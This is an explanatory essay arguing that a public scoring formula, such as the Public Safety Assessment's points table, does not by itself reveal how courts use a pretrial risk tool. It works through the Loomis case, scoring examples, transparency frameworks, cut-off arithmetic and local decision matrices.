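# Why a published formula still leaves the real use of a risk tool opaque

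## Risk tools and what a published formula contains

A risk tool is a procedure that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is. Courts consult risk tools when they decide whether to release someone before trial and what sentence to pass. Parole boards use them too, as do some child-welfare agencies when they choose which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Some tools are trade secrets. Others have a public formula, so anyone can look up the factors, the points for each factor and the rule that adds the points into a score. A public formula shows how a score is calculated, but what happens to the person afterwards depends on local rules, the records that staff enter and what officials do with the result. Outsiders often cannot see any of that.

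Risk tools began in probation and parole departments, which used them to plan supervision and treatment, and later spread to sentencing. They are now common before trial as well. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial tool, nearly half having adopted one in the previous five years. Most risk tools use plain statistics, though people often discuss them as artificial intelligence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk tools in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one real-world tool built with advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

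### From recorded facts to a decision

In a pretrial case, staff collect facts such as the person's age and past convictions from court and police records. The formula converts these facts into a score. A locally written table, called the decision matrix, turns the score into a recommendation, such as release with a certain level of supervision. A judge then makes the decision and may depart from the recommendation.

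Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put this into symbols. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts and f is the formula. A judge also forms a prediction, g(X, U, ε), where U covers things the records leave out, such as a show of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness. The judge then makes the decision, D, and may also consider aims like deterrence that have little to do with prediction. Publishing the formula reveals f, but not how staff recorded X or how judges get from a score to D.

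### Secret weights and the demand for open ones

Much of the pressure for public formulas grew out of disputes over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now called Equivant. One dispute reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores on all three scales, which run from one to ten. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation.

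Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a score whose weights were a trade secret. The court disagreed. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could have corrected any mistake in them. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. So the court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including one that the company has withheld the weights by claiming they are secret.

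A judge who reads such a warning learns that something is hidden, but not what it is. In Loomis's case, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said the tool counted being male as a risk factor in itself, while the state's lawyers said it only compared men with other men. Access to the formula would have settled the dispute quickly. The secrecy mattered more because ProPublica, a news organization, had reported two months earlier that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants in a Florida county as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

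Some governments began to ask for open formulas. In 2019, California's legislature funded a pretrial pilot program that aimed, among other things, to expand the use of tools "that make their factors, weights, and studies publicly available" (Sacramento County Probation Department, 2022). This wording does not mention the data behind the weights.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool from the philanthropic Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), met much of this demand early. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) listed every factor and every point. But some courts kept information about the tool's use secret. *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, a 2017 *Wired* article, reported that San Francisco's court had signed an agreement not to disclose "any information about the Tool". The law professors Robert Brauneis and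 Ellen Goodman had asked 16 courts for records on the PSA. Only five sent any documents, and four of those said their agreements with the foundation prevented them from discussing the tool. The foundation told *Wired* that it had wanted to stop others from copying the PSA without permission and no longer required confidentiality. Goodman thought the public had a more urgent need to know how governments chose and tested such tools than to see their code.

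### The PSA's factors and points

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp created the PSA for the foundation and finished it in 2013. Kentucky adopted it that year, and Arizona, New Jersey and Utah later did so statewide. *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which now trains and advises courts on the tool, also lists well over a hundred counties and cities, including Los Angeles County, with ten million people, and Harding County, New Mexico, with 657. The PSA applies to adults whom police have arrested and booked into jail and whose cases are still open. Staff don't need an interview to score it, and under the same organization's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), they must use only the nine official factors and their official definitions.

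The tool produces two scores and a flag. The failure-to-appear score covers missing a court hearing when the court responds with a warrant or something similar. The new-arrest score covers any arrest during release, including an arrest by summons. The violence flag is a yes-or-no warning that a person is more likely to be arrested for a violent offense. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Two of the nine factors have an extra line because the formula combines them with another fact.

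| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest: 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offense | – | – | 2 |
| Current violent offense and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
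| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more |
| Failure to appear in the past 2 years | 2 for one; 4 for two or more | 1 for one; 2 for two or more | – |
| Failure to appear more than 2 years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A second table converts each total into a score from 1 to 6. For violence, the court sees only whether there is a flag, not the score.

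| Score | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points | Violence points | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 7 | 9 to 13 | 6 or 7 | Yes |

The points were the same in 2016 and 2020, but one definition changed. The 2016 version counted a charge pending at the time of the offense, while the 2020 version counts one pending at the time of the arrest. The results can differ if police arrest someone long after the offense and another charge was filed in between. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, the current official description, uses the 2020 wording.

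### Scoring one defendant

Police have booked a hypothetical 20-year-old defendant into jail on a nonviolent charge. His only prior conviction is for a misdemeanor, and he has no pending charges, missed hearings or past sentences to jail or prison.

For failure to appear, only the conviction applies. It adds 1 point, and a total of 1 converts to a score of 2. For new arrest, his age adds 2 points and the misdemeanor conviction adds 1, for a total of 3, which converts to a score of 3. For violence, the conviction gives him his only point, which is too few for a flag. The conviction therefore counts toward all three totals, but most of his new-arrest points come from his age.

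A score is a rank on a scale, and converting it to a likelihood requires outcome data. A Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), reviewed by a researcher at Arnold Ventures, gives the failure rates in the data the developers used to build the tool. Among released defendants with a failure-to-appear score of 2, 15% missed court. Among those with a new-arrest score of 3, 23% had a new arrest, an outcome then called "new criminal activity". At a score of 6, the rates were 40% and 55%. These rates describe groups of past defendants on the original scales and may not hold everywhere. The formula would give our defendant a failure-to-appear score of 2 in both Fulton County, Georgia, and Pierce County, Washington, but in the studies collected in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*, 16% of released defendants missed court in Fulton County and 32.5% did in Pierce County.

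### What publication makes possible

The most immediate gain is that anyone can repeat the calculation. A defense lawyer with a client's record and the two tables can find an arithmetic mistake in a few minutes, which Loomis's lawyer could not do. Researchers can also score thousands of past cases and compare the scores with what happened. A 2023 study by the research institute RTI did this with the PSA's points for 6,437 bookings in Pierce County from 2017 and 2018. For new arrests, the AUC was 0.61, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than a coin toss.

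The published formula also shows that race, ethnicity, employment and home address are not among the nine factors, which rules out the kind of argument the Wisconsin parties had about gender. The tables cannot show whether the scores are equally accurate for different groups. A 2018 study in Kentucky found that Black defendants received lower failure-to-appear scores than white defendants who missed court at the same rate. A 2021 study in Lucas County, Ohio, found that Black defendants were more likely to receive a high score and then do nothing wrong. Both studies needed records of what people did after release.

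Finally, critics can object to a particular weight. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, studied the PSA in San Francisco and objected to the age rule, under which a defendant loses 2 of 13 possible new-arrest points on turning 23. With the same record at 23, our defendant would have 1 point instead of 3, and his score would fall from 3 to 2. In the developers' data, the rate of new criminal activity was 23% at a score of 3 and 15% at a score of 2, but a person's conduct doesn't change that much on the day he turns 23. Faddoul and colleagues also objected that simple addition ignores interactions between factors, such as age and past convictions. That is mostly right, although the violence total does contain one interaction, the extra point for a violent charge at 20 or younger.

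A more constructive challenge concerns the rule on old convictions, which counts convictions and sentences from a person's whole life toward the new-arrest total. DeMichele, Inkpen, Silver and Walker rescored jail admissions in a large jurisdiction in 2023, looking back only one to ten years. The shorter periods put fewer Black people in the high-risk group, and the scores predicted new arrests as well as before. The researchers could run this test only because the formula's rules for counting convictions were public.

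### The data behind the weights

The tables give the weights without the evidence for them. For example, a pending charge adds 3 points to the new-arrest total and a prior felony conviction adds 1, even though the pending charge may never lead to a conviction. Explaining this difference requires the developers' data and the statistical model they fitted to it, and Faddoul and colleagues reported in 2020 that neither was public. They suggested that the foundation release the model, its method for cleaning the data and an anonymized part of the records.

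*Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, an undated sheet on the Utah courts' website, outlines the development data, which comprised nine datasets with 1,515,051 cases. The researchers kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, since someone who stays in jail has no chance to miss court or be arrested again. They then searched 960 possible factors for the strongest predictors. Seven datasets came from states (Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Ohio, Maine and Virginia), and the other two came from the federal courts and the District of Columbia. Of the four states that now use the PSA statewide, only Kentucky contributed cases from its own courts. The records are also old, running from 2001 to 2011 according to Stanford Law School.

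The factsheet also quotes Lowenkamp on where the points came from. The developers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It yields an odds ratio for each factor, which is the number by which the odds of the outcome are multiplied when the factor is present. The developers based the points on these ratios and rounded them to make scoring easier. But the PSA adds its points, whereas odds ratios are multiplied, so the public formula can only approximate the model behind it. The approximation may be good, but without the original estimates or the data, outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy was lost or whether different points would have done as well.

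Later studies make up for part of this by testing the finished scores on new cases, but they cannot show how the developers chose among 960 factors or how studying only released defendants affected the weights. Published results also sometimes fail to replicate. When Lowenkamp and two colleagues studied Lucas County again in 2021, they could not reproduce the findings of a 2016 report on the PSA there, although their own analysis also found fewer missed hearings and new arrests after the county adopted the tool.

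The situation does not appear to have changed since 2020. A spokeswoman for the foundation told *Wired* in 2017 that it was preparing a dataset for outside researchers. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the current official page, promises public access to the factors and scoring methods but does not offer the development records or the fitted model. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could say only that the weights "appear to have been estimated using logistic regression", citing the 2019 Stanford factsheet.

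## Why knowing the formula is not knowing how the tool is used

If Arnold Ventures released the PSA's development data and statistical model, outsiders could check how the developers arrived at the points. They still could not tell whether a particular county recommends jail at a score of 4, or how often its judges ignore that recommendation. People use "transparency" both for knowing how a tool was built and for knowing how it is used, so a county can truthfully call its tool transparent while its residents know very little about what happens to defendants there.

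### Kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

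A system can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Creel describes cosmologists who ran the same model through two standard software packages. They knew the algorithm, but comparing the results revealed coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Creel's example for run transparency is a risk score that counts prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, the data will carry that bias, and nobody will find it by reading the algorithm or the code.

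The PSA's public tables provide functional transparency. A court would have to open its software and records to provide the other two forms in Creel's scheme. Even then, the scheme covers only the computation that produces the score, not what the county does with it.

*The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald, 2022), by the public finance writer David Heald, distinguishes nominal from effective transparency. Transparency is nominal when an organization complies with disclosure rules, or appears to, but obstacles to understanding keep the information from its audience. Effective transparency requires an audience that can obtain, understand and use the information. Heald calls the gap a "transparency illusion" and finds one in British public accounts. The United Kingdom scores highly on international indexes of fiscal transparency, yet for more than 25 years the Treasury denied that it favored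 public-private partnerships because they kept liabilities off the government's balance sheet. In 2018 the head of the civil service's management told a parliamentary committee that this was the main reason.

Heald also separates procedures, operations and events. British universities publish detailed rules for marking exams, which are procedures. They usually don't publish the marks each examiner gave a script or how the examiners settled their disagreements, which are operations. Events are reported results, such as a hospital's performance figures. The PSA's points are a procedure, and the number of people a county detained last year is an event. An outsider can know both without knowing the operations in between, which are how officials got from the points to the detentions.

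In 2016, Jenna Burrell asked why people fail to understand algorithms. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) lists her three answers: a company or government keeps the algorithm secret, the reader lacks the skill to read code, or machine learning works at a scale and in a way that doesn't match human reasoning. Burrell distinguished them because each needs its own remedy, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends to the institutions that govern algorithms.

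None of the three obstacles applies to the PSA's formula, which is public and simple enough to work out by hand. How the tool is used can still be secret, as it was in San Francisco. Burrell also observed that the inputs to an algorithm may be "entirely unknown or known only partially", which is closer to the problem with the PSA.

The use of a risk tool can also be opaque when nobody is keeping secrets. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list of sources to eight, some of which come from the social arrangements around the software. One is "epistemic dependence": people who divide up a complex job rely on colleagues whose work they cannot assess. Pretrial work fits this description. A clerk knows how she read an ambiguous record, a software supplier knows how the program handles a missing date, and the judge knows why he set a recommendation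 aside, but there may be nobody who could describe the whole process.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford dispute the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it, and they list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) highlights two that matter here. People who rely on transparency assume that a system will not change while they examine it, and transparency can give them false confidence. The PSA's points did not change between 2016 and 2020, but a county could have changed its cut-offs and replaced half its judges in those years. Checking the points every year would not have revealed either change.

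### The argument in four premises

The case against treating a public formula as sufficient runs as follows.

1. The use of a risk tool is transparent only if an outsider can tell how officials treat people under it, and why.
2. That treatment depends jointly on the recorded inputs, the formula, the cut-off, the local rules and the official who decides.
3. Publishing the formula settles only one of these five things.
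4. The other four can change while the formula stays the same.

Therefore, publishing the formula does not make the use of the tool transparent.

The standard in premise 1 is open to dispute, starting with who counts as an outsider. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of the public registers in which governments list their algorithms, quotes an earlier finding that transparency may help accountability "when there are actors capable of processing the information". Some critics, including Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, would therefore aim disclosure at oversight bodies and watchdogs rather than at citizens. But *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), on Canada's system for sorting visa applications, points out that information that suits auditors and technical experts often fails the people the decisions affect. The premise doesn't require every citizen to follow every detail.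 Still, an auditor with 10,000 case records and a defense lawyer with one client need different information, and a county that satisfies only one of them is only partly transparent.

Asking "why" can mean asking which rule the judge applied, or what reason was given for departing from it, without trying to read the judge's mind. Heald discusses the view that juries and hiring committees deliberate better in private, provided that the outcome becomes public. A court could accept that view and still record its reasons after deciding.

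*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) provides notation for the claim that treatment has several causes. A person with recorded attributes x receives a score s(x). The decision d(x) is 1 (detention) if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the cut-off, and 0 otherwise. The scoring formula s does not determine t, which depends on how much risk the decision-makers are prepared to accept, and two courts that agree on every score can still disagree about that.

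In real courts, d depends on x, s and t, but also on rules and people that the notation leaves out. In San Francisco, according to Faddoul and colleagues, the judge received guidelines for interpreting the scores, along with all the information that judges had before the tool was introduced. Local rules may also require a particular recommendation for certain charges, regardless of the score.

Premise 3 needs a qualification, since the formula does limit the other parts. The PSA's list of factors restricts what staff can enter, and its scale from 1 to 6 leaves only a few possible cut-offs. Outsiders can work out from a public formula which cut-offs a county could have chosen, but they need the county's own documents to learn which one it did choose.

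Premise 4 holds because the PSA's owner sets the points, while counties write their own decision matrices, train their own clerks and appoint or elect their own judges. A county can therefore treat people differently next year without anyone's permission, even if it publishes the same points.

### Three counties with the same formula

An invented example shows how much a published formula leaves open. Three counties use the same public formula, and each has 1,000 arrests a year. In each county, 200 people get each score from 1 to 4, 150 get a 5 and 50 get a 6. The counties differ in the score at which they recommend detention, how often judges follow that recommendation and how often judges detain someone without one. For simplicity, judges treat everyone with the same recommendation alike, whatever their score.

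| | County A | County B | County C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends detention from | Score 5 | Score 4 | Score 4 |
| People recommended for detention | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, detained | 180 (90%) | 200 (50%) | 160 (40%) |
| Other people | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, detained | 40 (5%) | 120 (20%) | 60 (10%) |
| Total detained | 220 | 320 | 220 |
| Chance of detention at scores 1 to 3 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
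| Chance of detention at score 4 | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of detention at scores 5 and 6 | 90% | 50% | 40% |

Counties A and C each detain 220 people, but the equal totals conceal differences in how they treat defendants with the same score. A defendant with a score of 4 has a 5% chance of detention in County A and a 40% chance in County C. At a score of 5, the chance is 90% in County A and 40% in County C. If the same 1,000 people passed through both counties, County A would detain 180 of those with a score of 5 or 6, and County C would detain 80. County C would therefore release at least 100 people whom County A would detain, and would instead detain at least 100 people with lower scores whom County A would release.

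Publishing the cut-off as well would not fully show how the tool is used. Counties B and C have the same formula and cut-off, but County B detains 100 more people.

Even the formula, the cut-off and the total together don't identify the practice. Let p be the share of people recommended for detention whom judges detain, and q the share of everyone else whom they detain. In a county with County C's cut-off and total,

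400p + 600q = 220.

County C, with p = 40% and q = 10%, is one solution. Another is p = 55% and q = 0, which describes judges who often release people despite a recommendation to detain them, but never detain anyone without one. A third is p = q = 22%, where judges detain the same share of people whatever the tool recommends. An outsider who knew the formula, the distribution of scores, the cut-off and the total could not tell these counties apart.

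The adherence rate, the share of all decisions that match the recommendation, also does not show by itself how judges use the tool. In County B, judges follow 200 recommendations to detain and 480 to release, for a rate of 68%. In County C, the figures are 160 and 540, for a rate of 70%. The rates are nearly equal even though County B's judges detain people despite a recommendation to release twice as often as County C's, because the adherence rate combines departures in both directions.

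A table of how many people each county detained and released at each score would distinguish all of these cases, but it would not show the reasons for any single decision. It also would not show whether clerks had scored people correctly. If County A's clerks overlooked old convictions and County C's did not, a score of 4 would mean something different in each county.

The example also shows why "jointly" belongs in premise 2. If County A lowered its cut-off from 5 to 4 and its judges kept their habits, they would detain 180 of the 200 people with a score of 4, up from 10. In the county where p and q are both 22%, the same change would affect nobody. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on the judges, and someone who studied each part separately could still misjudge the result. These numbers are invented, so they show that such differences are possible but can't be used to estimate how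 large they are in real courts.

### Objections from defenders of open formulas

Defenders of open formulas can reply that this undervalues what publication achieves. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the dispute over whether risk tools are fair has stalled because people define fairness in incompatible ways, and they would put transparency first. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their article, describes one of their cases, in which a Mr. Rodríguez was refused parole because of an error in his COMPAS assessment.

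An example from Corbett-Davies and Goel also supports this side. A bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants could score people only by neighborhood and ignore their income and credit history. If applicants from the same neighborhood default at similar rates, whatever their group, the scores would pass a standard statistical test of fairness called calibration. The bank could still refuse creditworthy people because of where they live. Anyone who saw the formula would notice that income was missing.

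This is a good reason to publish formulas, and none of the four premises counts against it. The argument is that publication may be necessary but is not sufficient. Rudin and her co-authors were also writing about COMPAS, whose formula was secret. The PSA's formula is already public, and the differences between Counties B and C remain. Even Rodríguez would have needed more than the weights, because finding a mistake in a score requires seeing the answers that staff entered as well as the rule for adding them up.

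*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) notes that explanations can mislead people when they describe only a small piece of a complex system. A defendant who reads that the PSA ignores race may conclude that race plays no part in the decision, but the tables show only that race is not a factor in the score.

Counties sometimes publish the other parts too, including their decision matrices, and outsiders then know more about how the tool is used. This is consistent with the argument, because they learn it from the matrix and not from the formula. A matrix is also still a procedure in Heald's sense, so Counties B and C could publish identical matrices and still use the tool differently.

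Readers also have to be able to connect the documents to one another. They cannot use a matrix from 2022 to explain detentions from 2025 if the county revised it in between. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, cites earlier research in which fragmented documentation made public algorithms hard to trace. Heald adds that the volume of material can overwhelm readers, and that a government could release too much on purpose. So a county may publish its documents and still leave outsiders unable to tell what happens to a defendant with a score of 4.

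### Are human judges any more transparent?

A different objection is that the standard is unfair to risk tools. Judges decided bail for centuries without publishing any formula, and nobody can directly observe a judge's reasoning. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people who demand transparency from algorithms apply a double standard. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) describes the worry that demanding full transparency seems to hold AI to a higher standard than other decision-makers. On this view, a court becomes more transparent when it adds a public formula to a judge's opaque reasoning, and critics should welcome the change.

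*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how opaque judges are. It examines 22,361 bail decisions that 21 magistrates made in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which let the defendant go without paying first, and a secured bond, which required money. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the case, that would reproduce these choices.

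For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the researchers found a tree that matched at least 85% of the decisions. That figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had first removed the cases that no good tree could predict, about 18% of the total. If 18% of a magistrate's cases were removed, a tree that matched 85% of the rest would match only about 70% of all the cases. Even so, most magistrates followed fairly regular patterns.

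The patterns differed between magistrates. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them alike 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the researchers' models produced opposite results in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Whether a young defendant went free could depend on which magistrate was on duty, and he could not have learned this from any published document.

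That supports part of the objection, because human judgment can be inconsistent in ways that defendants cannot see, and a public formula at least treats the same recorded facts the same way. But the objection is a comparison between a judge and a formula, and a court that adopts the PSA uses both. If the magistrates in a county disagree about young defendants, publishing a points table doesn't reveal it.

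The argument also applies the same standard to courts with and without a risk tool, because Premise 1 concerns how officials treat people and why. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues similarly that an opaque procedure can threaten people's autonomy whether a machine or a human carries it out, so the same concern justifies asking both for transparency. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that the two differ in practice, because people have long worked on ways to handle bias and opacity in human decisions but are still discovering what can go wrong with algorithms.

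The Harris County study shows how outsiders can learn what magistrates do in practice. A 2019 court settlement gives the public access to data on defendants, charges, bail decisions and the magistrates who made them. The researchers also read the paperwork for 100 of the decisions that the trees could not predict. Some contained form errors, and in others the magistrate knew about charges in another county or details of the offense that the database lacked. One magistrate released a man accused of family assault, while another case with the same charge ended in a secured bond because the violence was worse. The researchers learned how magistrates behaved from records of individual decisions, and some of their reasons from written notes. Both sources would be just as useful in a court that had a formula.

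The double-standard objection still has some force as a warning about policy. If a county had to publish detailed records only after it adopted a risk tool, it could avoid the work by leaving bail decisions entirely to its judges, and the public would know less than before. Requiring disclosure for all bail decisions would remove that incentive.

### A secret formula with public results

Suppose instead that County A kept its formula secret but published its cut-offs, the number of people detained and released at each score, and what happened after release, with separate figures for each racial group. Outsiders would learn that judges detained 135 of the 150 people with a score of 5. They could compare the treatment of Black and white defendants with the same score. They could also see when the county changed its practice, which they could not learn from the formula.

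Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose using error rates and outcomes for different groups as a first check. They regard organizations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, who may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They argue that these figures can be published without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system, the dangers companies often cite against disclosure. If the figures show strong disparities, the organization should have to justify them or disclose more.

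Pretrial detention limits the method. The county can count failures only among the people it releases, so nobody can count the detained people whom the judge could safely have released. Published results would therefore reveal mistaken releases much better than mistaken detentions.

They would also do little for an individual who suspects an error. A defendant in County A with a score of 5 would know that judges detain 90% of people like him, but not why his score was 5 or whether it should have been 3. American lending law offers a partial solution. O'Shaughnessy explains that a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, but need not describe exactly how each factor affected the application. Some analysts doubt that these notices help consumers much, but the defendant would at least learn from a similar notice which entries in his record to check.

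Full results show more about how a county treats defendants as a group than a public formula does, even if the formula behind those results is secret. The public formula is more useful to a defendant who wants to check his own score, provided he can also see what the clerk entered.

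## Cut-offs and the tables that turn scores into recommendations

The PSA's points give our defendant a failure-to-appear score of 2 and a new-arrest score of 3. A judge cannot act on those numbers until someone has decided which scores should lead to release, which to supervision and which to something stricter. Nevada's pretrial tool, for example, has ten questions worth up to two points each. According to the Media Mobilizing Project, an activist group that surveyed US pretrial tools, 0 to 4 points counts as low risk, 5 to 10 as moderate and anything above that as higher risk. Defendants with 4 and 5 points may have almost identical records, but they get different labels, and judges often see only the label.

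Outcome data can show how many people with 5 points missed court or were arrested again, but how many is too many is a value judgment that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The cost of each mistake

An official can err by restricting someone who would have done no harm, or by leaving alone someone who goes on to do harm. Let a be how bad the first error is, b how bad the second is, and p the probability that a given person will do harm if left alone. Assume for now that restricting people always prevents the harm.

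Restricting the person is a mistake only if he would have done no harm, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Leaving him alone has an expected cost of pb. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

pb > (1 − p)a,

which rearranges to

p > a/(a + b).

The cut-off depends only on how bad it is to miss a harm relative to wrongly restricting someone. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and officials should restrict only people who are more likely than not to do harm. If missing a harm is four times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

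Our defendant falls between these two cut-offs. In the developers' data, 23% of released defendants with a new-arrest score of 3 were arrested again. An official who considers the two mistakes equally bad would not restrict him, but one who considers a missed arrest four times as bad as a needless restriction would. The decision changes at a ratio of about 3.3, so an official who considers a missed arrest three times as bad would not restrict him either.

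How serious a mistake is also depends on the restriction and the harm. A month in jail can make an innocent person lose a job, while a monthly phone call is a small burden, so a low cut-off may be reasonable for phone calls and unreasonable for jail. Missing a hearing is usually less serious than committing a new crime, but many tools combine the two in one score, so a single cut-off has to serve for both. The Media Mobilizing Project found that 68% of 267 jurisdictions used such a tool.

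Lowering a cut-off restricts more people who would do no harm but misses fewer who would. Suppose 1,000 people fall into five groups of 200, whose chances of doing harm are 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%. A cut-off of 50% restricts only the last group, and a cut-off of 20% restricts the last three.

| | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People restricted | 200 | 600 |
| Wrongly restricted | 80 | 340 |
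| Harms missed | 190 | 50 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 1:1 | 270 | 390 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 1:4 | 840 | 540 |

The lower cut-off prevents 140 more harms and wrongly restricts 260 more people. Each cut-off has the lower weighted total of errors under its own ratio, so neither is simply more accurate than the other.

Restrictions don't always prevent harm. If supervision prevents only a share e of the harms, the cut-off rises to a/(a + eb). With a ratio of 1:4 and supervision that prevents half the harms, the cut-off becomes 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33, and our defendant's 23% no longer justifies supervising him. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), summarizes studies of supervision, most of which did not find a reduction in arrests. Two studies also found that supervising people who were already likely to succeed had no effect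 or made their outcomes worse.

### One defendant in two cities

A PSA matrix has the failure-to-appear score on one axis and the new-arrest score on the other, and each cell contains a level of supervision. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) describes in detail the matrix San Francisco used when it tried out the tool from mid-2016 to mid-2017. The lowest of its four levels was release with court reminders. The second added phone reporting twice a week, and the third required four reports a week, at least two of them in person. The strictest level was "Release Not Recommended".

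Our defendant's scores of 2 and 3 put him at the lowest level. He would have received reminders and reported to nobody.

The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* sets out five levels. The columns below are new-arrest scores, and dashes mark pairs of scores that cannot occur under the PSA's point system.

| Failure-to-appear score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
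| 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | – |
| 3 | – | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 4 | – | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 5 | – | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| 6 | – | – | – | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 5 |

For example, someone with a failure-to-appear score of 2 has exactly one failure-to-appear point. That person can have at most 8 new-arrest points, which convert to a score of 5, so the last cell in that row is empty.

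Our defendant falls under Level 2, release with administrative supervision. Pretrial staff would meet him once at the start, then phone him and check for new arrests every month. These conditions are light, but a person with the same scores faced none of them under San Francisco's matrix.

His age also affects his recommendation in New Orleans but not in San Francisco. If he were 23, his new-arrest score would fall to 2, and he would drop to Level 1 in New Orleans, with no supervision. In San Francisco he was already at the lowest level, so the points for age that Faddoul and colleagues criticized would not have changed his recommendation.

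Both cities also adjust the level for a violence flag, and San Francisco had special rules for certain charges. The number of levels varies elsewhere too. The Media Mobilizing Project found that in 2018, New Jersey's matrix for the PSA had six levels and Wisconsin's had four.

### How a county fills in the cells

APPR advises each county to write its matrix with a team that includes judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police, and jail and pretrial staff. The team chooses a level for each cell with a typical person in mind. It also considers what supervision the county can provide, and APPR suggests revising the matrix if those resources change. A cell can therefore reflect the size of the pretrial staff as well as the team's view of the risk.

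The county has not used the tool yet, so the team must do this without knowing how often local people with each score miss court or get arrested again. As a temporary guide, APPR offers results from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, where people with a score of 1 succeeded about 90% of the time. APPR tells counties to collect their own results and then adjust the matrix.

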